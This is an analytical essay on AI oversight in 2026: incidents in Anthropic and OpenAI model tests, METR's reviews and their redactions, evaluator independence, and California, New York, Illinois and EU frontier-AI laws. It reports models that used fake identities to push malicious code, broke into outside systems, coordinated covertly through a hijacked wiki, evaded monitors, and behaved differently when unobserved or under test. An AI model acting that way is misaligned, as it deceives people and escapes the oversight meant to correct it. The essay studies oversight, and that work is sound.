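On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own tests of Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used false identities to pressure a real software developer to approve harmful code. This time the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so a faulty connection can't be part of the explanation. Anthropic published its August rating before it had reviewed the institute's transcripts.

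### Which claims the incidents weaken

The incidents most weaken the assumption that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved. Mowshowitz criticizes the report's reliance on monitoring on these grounds, and Casar saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the break-ins.

They also weaken the case that unknown context-dependent misalignment would do little harm. The three incidents from the first search involved 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. But when Anthropic simulated the main features of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The low count mostly reflects how seldom the models met such a situation, so it is weak evidence of how they behave in one.

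Anthropic argues that the incidents involved no new kind of misalignment, because it had described milder biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier system cards. For instance, Fable 5 had justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. Anthropic had seen these forms of misbehaviour before, but not at this severity, and its definition of "known" covers both form and severity. Its audits had missed the severe version because it depended on unusual circumstances, so by the company's own definition that version was unknown until July.

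In its March review of Opus 4.6, METR relied partly on the model's weeks in public use "without major incidents". The January break-in doesn't contradict that record, because it involved an early version of the model that the public wasn't using, in a test without the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

However, METR wrote its review about two months after a break-in that nobody had yet discovered, so the lack of known incidents was weaker evidence than it seemed. The strength of such evidence also depends on the type of incident. Millions of users would probably notice a model that caused a blackout or openly threatened people, but they would be much less likely to notice one that quietly got into a company's database, which the company itself might miss. METR's suspicion in March that the alignment assessment had missed other misbehaviour has held up better.

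Several of Anthropic's claims are consistent with the incidents. None came close to a catastrophe, so they don't contradict its rating of "low" for catastrophic harm. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their exercises, worked together or tried to conceal what they had done. It also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

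The incidents are not direct evidence against Claim 1 either, because the models left a full record of their actions. But they give it little support, since a search of transcripts can only find misbehaviour that transcripts reveal. The follow-up work on Mythos 5 adds a little doubt. The model was more likely to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Studies of its internal workings also gave weak evidence that it sometimes wrote with more confidence than its internal state warranted. Neither finding shows a strong ability to deceive, but both matter because Anthropic relies on written reasoning for much of its evidence about what models are doing.

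Anthropic has since added monitoring and tested it on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that can block a model's actions as it works caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that check written reasoning afterwards caught two of the incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, which worries the company most. The added monitoring raises *s* considerably for behaviour like that in the three incidents. Anthropic expects its tests to have other gaps.

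### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

In the same simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks changes in training may be responsible. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they are aware of being evaluated.

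A lower score alone doesn't show that a model is safer. A model exactly as reckless as Mythos 5 would also score 30% if it recognised the test in five runs out of eight and behaved perfectly in those. Its developers would think they had made it safer, when it had only become harder to test.

Awareness of being tested could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. If they attacked because they thought nobody could get hurt, they might be more careful on the real internet. Awareness may make a model look better if it thinks its conduct is being examined, but worse if it treats the test as a game without consequences. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these results to the real world.

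Anthropic has some better evidence for the training explanation. When it added more alignment exercises to a model's reinforcement learning, biased reasoning became less common on a test it had kept out of training. The researchers changed the training themselves, so they can infer more about cause than they could by comparing finished models. But they still measured the effect with a test, so the institute's concern could apply there too.

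### OpenAI's incidents

OpenAI staff did see a warning sign, the models' unauthorised communication in late May, but nobody escalated it. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes another case, which became public in September. OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. OpenAI had apparently known about this for months.

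In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) say that METR's August investigation revealed much worse problems than OpenAI's first announcements had implied. They are prominent opponents of building more powerful AI, but the late-May warning supports them on this point. If staff see a danger and don't report it, the public is no more able to detect it than if nobody had seen it.

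These events should also change outsiders' estimates of *p*. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president treated the incidents as part of wider patterns. If models from two leading companies attacked outside systems within months of each other, a third company's models may well be capable of the same behaviour. With *s* at 60%, raising *p* from 10% to 20% raises the probability remaining after a clean search from 4.3% to 9.1%.

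In July Anthropic urged other developers to search their own records, as it had done. Before 23 July, Anthropic itself could have said that it knew of no such incident. A developer that has disclosed no incidents may have had none, but outsiders can't credit it with a clean record until they know whether it has searched and how thoroughly.

### METR's review of the August report

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the report's misalignment section for METR. Their best guess, published on 20 October, was that the catastrophic risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training.

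They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who estimated *s* from the public report would therefore have put it too high.

METR and Anthropic reached the same rating for different reasons. Anthropic argued that severe misalignment was unlikely and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage. METR relied mostly on the models being unable to cause catastrophic harm even if they were misaligned. That inability is a reasonable basis for judging the models of July 2026, but it may not last long.

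Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has severe hidden misalignment, and that safeguards would stop half of the resulting catastrophes. If such a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being capable of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is 1 in 40,000. If its successor has a 1 in 10 chance, the risk is 1 in 400, even though the developer's searches find no more than before. Anthropic might not foresee that change, because its most concrete capability tests no longer register improvement.

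## Independent review: access, redaction and the right to publish

Some of the evidence that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring never reached the public, so readers of the October review had to take METR's word for it. Whether they should depends on how competent METR is and how free it is to disagree with the company. That freedom has six parts:

- money: who pays the reviewer, and who could stop paying;
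- personal ties: whether the reviewers are friends, relatives or former colleagues of the people they assess;
- choice of questions: whether the reviewer or the company decides what to investigate;
- access: which models, records and employees the reviewer can examine;
- control over publication: whether the company can change, cut or block the findings;
- power to act: whether anything has to happen if the findings are bad.

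A reviewer can be free to publish but have little access, or the reverse. An academic critic with no ties to a developer can publish anything but has only public documents to work from, while a consultant in the developer's office might see everything and publish none of it.

### Four kinds of outside work

An evaluator needs access to the model it is testing, and usually a good deal of help from the developer. When METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, Anthropic gave it ten business days of access with the model's reasoning visible. METR ran only a few tests. It relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

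Evaluators can test safeguards too. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In October 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI.

A reviewer of an argument judges whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion, as METR does with Anthropic's risk reports. A compliance auditor compares what a company did with what it promised, and so needs the company's records. An incident investigator needs logs and witnesses, as METR did in August for the Hugging Face break-in.

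A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. For instance, a compliance auditor could have found the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters by checking whether they were running, but a reviewer who read only the company's argument would have had little reason to look.

### The terms of METR's engagements

METR worked under very different terms over the course of 2026.

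| Engagement | What METR could examine | What the company could do to the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of Anthropic's early 2026 reports (March and May) | The unredacted sabotage report and other non-public material | Veto publication | METR published both, with serious criticisms |
| Frontier Risk Report (May) | The best internal models of four companies, and private information about how they used and monitored AI | Redact non-public information about itself, or leave silently before approving any; no right to approve the report | All four companies stayed |
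| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment (October) | The internal version of the August report, and nothing else | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions, some minor changes |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic (November) | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

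A company's veto over publication can make a reviewer's approval less informative even if the company never uses it. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that a system is safe, and the reviewer approves 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. Approval then raises the reader's confidence to 95%. If fear of a veto leads the reviewer to change half of its rejections to approvals, it will approve 95% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones, and approval will raise the reader's confidence only to 86%. If the company does use its veto, the public sees no review and may not know that one took place.

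There is no sign that Anthropic used its veto this way in October. Jurkovic and colleagues said they changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks, and their harshest judgements appeared in full.

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR asked whether AI agents inside the four companies could set themselves up to run without human knowledge or permission. It thought they plausibly could on a small scale, but not in a way that would be hard to shut down. The companies saw a draft a week before its release and could comment on it but not block publication. METR called this a "meaningful improvement" on earlier arrangements, but said the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

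METR acknowledged that any company that disliked the findings could have left, and readers might never have known that it had taken part. METR reported redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it contested them only when it had fairly strong reasons, because it needed good working relationships with the companies. A commenter under the report argued that the evaluator is the more dependent party in that relationship. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main question. That is ordinary editing, but the exit option is more serious because a company could have used it to keep a well-supported finding from being published.

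METR warned in 2025 that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game a review, so its reviews are most useful when the developer is basically cooperating.

### The November 2026 assessment

In the November assessment, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff from 12 August to 29 October and included about fifteen interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models.

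Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR calling the access unprecedented. It covered measurements from each stage of training, the computing power Anthropic had used, test scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

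METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main published evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

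The result surprised METR's own team, according to Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt, of METR's technical staff, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The evidence changed the minds of people who had expected something else, which is a small point in its favour for readers who can't see it.

On the same day, METR published its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

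METR's access revealed something that readers of the public report could not have found. In public, Anthropic had acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

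The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false, but it left out how close the guess was. That mattered a great deal because the company had said the risk might become a concern if the pace doubled. Cotra, who works at METR but describes the review as her colleagues' work, went further than they did. After reading it alongside Anthropic's policy, she thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

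### What the redactions took away

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on evidence that Anthropic had removed. It printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to conceal.

It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. This ambiguity makes the loss larger, because readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. If METR had counted break-ins in a set of logs, readers would only have needed to trust it to report the count honestly.

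Such judgements can substantially change the published result. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis of the index, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Readers need other evidence to choose between these explanations, and most of the best evidence is missing. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so the public can read METR's finding that there were no obvious ones but can't examine how METR looked for them.

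On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report and the basis for the redactions. Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote on Anthropic's behalf that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers' work. White conceded that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

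Safety and commercial reasons for redaction deserve different weight. Redacting a training method could make the world safer by keeping it from a reckless competitor, but it can also protect Anthropic's profits by keeping it from competitors in general. An outsider cannot tell which redactions the company would have made for safety alone.

Byrne (2026) replied that day in a letter with the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but did not think this prevented a parliamentary committee from reading it in private. He added that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

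Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic says it worries that rivals would learn from the material, but a confidential copy would reach them only if somebody leaked it. A leak is a real risk because attackers target any organisation that holds such information. METR disclosed two security incidents this year, though it believes that neither exposed anything sensitive. But Anthropic accepted a similar risk when it let METR's staff see the evidence, and it could let committee members read the report in a secure room without giving them a copy. It is less clear whether members of Parliament could interpret evidence that had left specialists unsure. They would probably need expert advisers, who would also need access.

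Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with allowing the investigation at all and would accept the redactions if it could not have happened without them. He also wants the US Congress to subpoena the company, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested. A subpoena would legally require Anthropic to cooperate, so an investigation would not depend on its permission.

### Is METR independent enough?

In September, Amodei promised that a team such as METR's would have ongoing access like an employee's, and compared the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that the company could remove it at any time.

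METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges also doubts that METR is financially independent. It takes no cash from developers, but the tokens they give it may be worth millions of dollars. According to Gyges, METR also received $10 million from a programme at RAND, the research organisation, which got its money from Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the RAND money would end up, but admits having no proof.

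METR's published policies address some of these concerns. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments of companies. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it probably doesn't depend on any single $10 million grant to survive.

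These rules deal with direct payment better than with Gyges's chain, because a rule about a company's employees does not cover its investors. A funding policy also can't do much about friendship. METR could start paying for its tokens, but it would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models, which are not for sale.

Whether METR is too small to review Anthropic depends on the task. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment took about 27 person-weeks, roughly half a year's work for one person. That may be enough to answer one well-chosen question about the pace of research, but it would be far too little to monitor everything Anthropic's staff and AI agents do.

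We can't tell from METR's record whether it is too friendly to Anthropic. METR has told the company that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and its reasoning had serious gaps, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. But in all five of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, from October 2025 to November 2026, METR agreed that the risk was low or very low. Anthropic's ratings may have been right, but a reviewer willing to criticise everything except the conclusion would have left the same record. A review in which METR rejected an overall risk rating, and Anthropic then changed its plans, would be much better evidence of independence.

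Gyges's objection that access can be revoked is the hardest to answer, and METR's own account of its pilot supports it. METR can't compel a company to grant it access, continue that access or act on its findings. Its strongest sanction is to publish, and a company that expected a damaging report could end the access first. People might notice if a well-known evaluator left, which would do the company some harm, but they wouldn't learn what the evaluator had been about to find.

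### Evaluators inside the company

A month after Amodei's promise, Anthropic set out its own criteria for evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Under these criteria, evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong, for instance because a model pretends to share the aims its trainers want. They also need independence, which means holding no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally. The post also announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

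This removes the most troubling term of the earlier reviews but does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence. The November assessment came out three weeks later with most of the key evidence missing. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. It aims to help evaluators understand its systems as well as it does, and to share evidence and reasoned conclusions with everyone else.

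Embedded evaluators could do things that visiting reviewers can't. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects them to watch models during training, follow release decisions, talk to staff, check that the company keeps its commitments and report incidents. An embedded evaluator might have asked Anthropic to search its records for break-ins sooner. But embedded evaluators are also more likely than visitors to befriend staff, and may come to share the staff's view of which problems are normal.

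The consultancy Accenture will supply another team through its AI business, Faculty. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the managers who run its evaluation business would still have a reason to keep Anthropic happy. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a finding that frontier models were unsafe could hurt that business as well as the evaluation business.

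Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also describes open questions about the field's independence and the state of its science.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Cotra's proposal would let readers rely less on an evaluator's independence. She wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists have to trust their honesty but not their judgement on difficult questions.

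Publishing detailed reviews would help developers learn from each other. Competitors face social and legal barriers to sharing detailed information in private, so they mostly learn about each other's safety work from public papers and reports, which seldom contain enough detail to copy. Scientists outside the companies could also help set standards. They would be harmed by a catastrophe but gain much less than employees do from moving fast, so they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed. Finally, the public could judge the reviewers. If a reviewer publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the review was rigorous, and a company can hire a lenient reviewer without anyone noticing.

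The first benefit seems to conflict with Anthropic's reason for redacting, since Cotra wants competitors to learn from the evidence and Anthropic wants to prevent that. Anthropic's argument is strongest for the November assessment, which was about the pace of research, because details of how a company doubled its pace would help rivals go faster. The argument would be much weaker as a reason to withhold an account of how monitoring failed, because details of how a company monitors its agents would mostly help rivals monitor theirs.

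Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to leave some things out of their reports. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR described its methods in an appendix but did not publish its prompts or code. She thinks a careful reader of that report can still interpret the findings about as well as she can, which is not true of the November assessment.

### Bank supervisors and financial auditors

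Older forms of inspection combine the six parts of independence differently. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with those of American bank supervisors and the auditor of an American listed company.

| Part | METR at Anthropic | Bank supervisor | Financial auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Donations, plus free tokens from developers | Largely fees that banks must pay by law | The company pays; a committee of its board chooses the auditor |
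| Personal ties | METR's own policy, with disclosure | Legal limits on investments and on later jobs at the bank | No shares in the client; limits on family ties; the lead partner changes every five years |
| Choice of questions | By agreement, and often the developer's own argument | The supervisor decides | Public accounting and auditing standards |
| Access | By agreement | A legal right to the bank's records | The company must cooperate or risk losing a clean opinion |
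| Publication | Public reports, after redaction | Findings about individual banks are mostly secret | A short public opinion; the working papers stay private |
| Power to act | None | Can order changes, impose fines and remove managers | Can refuse a clean opinion or resign |

Bank supervisors and auditors do not publish most of their evidence. The public tolerates this from supervisors because they can act on what they find, and from auditors because detailed standards define a clean opinion and a regulator inspects their work. METR has no such powers and no settled standards to apply, so it has a greater need to show its evidence. Secrecy that is acceptable at a bank is therefore harder to justify at Anthropic, and Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors makes the present arrangement look better than it is.

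Gyges somewhat exaggerates the contrast by writing that bank regulators send people to prison, since imprisonment requires prosecutors and courts. Regulators also don't always use their legal powers. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks, but they had not forced it to fix the problems in time.

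Financial auditing shows the risk of having clients pay their own reviewers. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a body to inspect auditors.

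Esther Duflo and colleagues published better evidence about payment in 2013, from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and these factories then cut their pollution.

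The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect was due to the payment alone. It also measured something that anyone with the right instrument could check, which is not yet possible for the risk of an AI catastrophe. Still, it is good evidence for the pooled funding that Anthropic says it would prefer. Developers could start such a pool without waiting for a government if each paid in a fixed share of revenue and let someone else assign the evaluators.

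### Levels of assurance

Readers also need to be able to tell a light review from a deep one. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the developer gives them. At the highest, they verify the company's claims continuously and would detect an attempt to deceive them, which might be enough to support a treaty between countries that distrust each other. The paper recommends the first level as a starting point for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The top two levels need methods that don't exist yet.

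The levels serve roughly the same purpose for AI as "limited" and "reasonable" assurance do for accountants, and they would have made METR's two autumn publications easier to compare. For the October review, METR read one internal document, while in November it had months of data and could question the staff who produced that data. Both publications led to statements that the risk was low, and a newspaper reader could easily have given them equal weight.

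A single scale describes only how much the auditor could check. An auditor might reach the third level and still publish one sentence, which would leave the public little to check. Developers should therefore state both the level and the share of the important evidence that they allowed the auditor to publish.

Even the November assessment would probably fall well short of the upper levels. METR worked mostly from data that Anthropic supplied, without unrestricted access to the systems that produced it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic altered any figures, and it had little reason to invent results that alarmed people. To catch a developer that falsified its results, an evaluator would need to draw its own samples from the company's records, rerun some of the tests on the models, and compare the reported computing power with readings from the data centres.

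## Consequences for being wrong

A claim is more credible when a false one would have consequences for the speaker, who then has a reason not to lie. METR's strongest sanction is publicity, so a developer willing to accept some embarrassment could ignore its findings. Since January 2026, new laws have begun to add other consequences.

In an earlier example, a developer called 99% of its safe systems and 95% of its unsafe ones safe, so its statement raised a listener's confidence that a system was safe only from 80% to 81%. Suppose the developer recognises half of its unsafe systems, and a heavy penalty for lying leads it to call only 10% of those safe. If it still calls 95% of the other half safe, it calls about 53% of all its unsafe systems safe, and its statement raises the listener's confidence from 80% to 88%. The penalty doesn't reduce false statements about unsafe systems the developer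 fails to recognise, unless the law also punishes carelessness.

The law can punish a developer for lying about a risk, for breaking its published policy or for causing harm. Penalties for harm apply whatever the developer said, but they come too late for the victims, and a company can't pay more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment proof" problem in 1986. A company worth $730 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay at most 15 cents for each dollar lost, so it would have too little reason to prevent the disaster. Penalties for lies and broken promises can apply before anyone is hurt, and the new American laws on frontier AI rely mainly on them.

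### What California's SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which took effect in January 2026. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Computing power is a rough guide to danger. If training became three times as efficient, a model that needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations would need about 0.7 × 10²⁶ and fall below the threshold with the same abilities. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

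A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators and the risks of using models internally. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and it can do this in a system card. It sends summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public has no right to see them.

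SB 53 sets no minimum standard for thresholds or safeguards, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. xAI, for example, set a numerical limit on dishonesty and a week later released a coding model that gave dishonest answers 71.9% of the time, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The company argued that the limit didn't apply to a model built for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but such a release could now bring a penalty, which a company could most easily avoid by leaving the number out of its framework.

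A developer can also rewrite its framework without anyone's approval, provided that it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

The law separately bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. It also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban could cover an interview, because it isn't limited to formal reports. It does not apply to statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely says "very low risk" without having looked at the test results acts in good faith, but perhaps not reasonably.

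The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Gallagher wrote in 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million every 26 minutes.

Earlier drafts of the law were stricter. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. A draft described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. The Attorney General therefore has to learn of broken promises from the company, its employees, or critics who compare its published documents.

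### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
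- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour.

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident did not trigger California's AI law because the break-in had not killed or injured anybody, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A late amendment had also narrowed some of the law's incident categories to incidents that cause harm. This leaves out near misses, which could warn officials in time to act.

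On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who suspected that the request might also hinder competitors. It might, but the gap in the law exists regardless of OpenAI's motives.

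Because California has no routine inspections, enforcement depends heavily on whistleblowers. SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing employees who have reasonable cause to report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If such an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report probably contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing without the report. This demanding standard matters because an employer can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone.

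SB 53's whistleblower protection is also limited to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, although California's general whistleblower law protects other staff who report violations. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protection. The law protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists.

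Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the action taken, and inform directors at least quarterly. An OpenAI employee who saw the models' unauthorised communication in May might have used such a channel. But the employee would first have had to recognise the behaviour as a substantial danger to the public, which nobody at OpenAI seems to have done.

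### New York, Illinois and the European Union

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main dates | In force since January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Regular outside audit | No | No | Yes, annually | No, but the Code of Practice generally calls for outside evaluators |
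| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought it close to California's law, so, as in California, developers write the framework that officials will hold them to. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the state postponed enforcement until January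 2027. The main gain is that developers must report an incident to officials within three days, whereas California allows up to fifteen.

Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring annual independent audits. These begin in 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors need suitable experience and access to all necessary material (DLA Piper, 2026), and they may not have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the developer must also keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, which would help investigators if a fault came to light later.

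An audit makes it much easier to find out that a developer has broken a promise, but it can't make up for a weak promise. Gallagher expects that an auditor comparing Anthropic's conduct with its legal framework would probably find that it complied, because the company designed that framework to be easy to pass. In Illinois, California and New York, only the state can enforce the law. Greenberg Traurig notes that the Illinois act gives private citizens no right to sue.

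The European Union asks developers for something closer to a safety case. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, so it must show compliance in another way.

Under the Code, a developer must give the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before putting a model on the market. The developer must explain in the report why the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe because it can't complete a certain kind of cyberattack, and state that the argument fails if anyone gets the model to complete one. The AI Office can ask for more information and the Commission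 can evaluate the model itself, so a vague report is riskier for the developer than it would be in California. A company with $20 billion in revenue could face a $600 million fine.

Developers still choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. In its Frontier Governance Framework, which it names as its document for both the Code and SB 53, OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as "exploratory". It also commits to little outside checking, saying only that it "may solicit" input from experts. The Code doesn't require developers to publish the full Model Report, so the public has to rely on the AI Office to find the report's weaknesses. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened at that stage.

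### A test case: GPT-5.3-Codex

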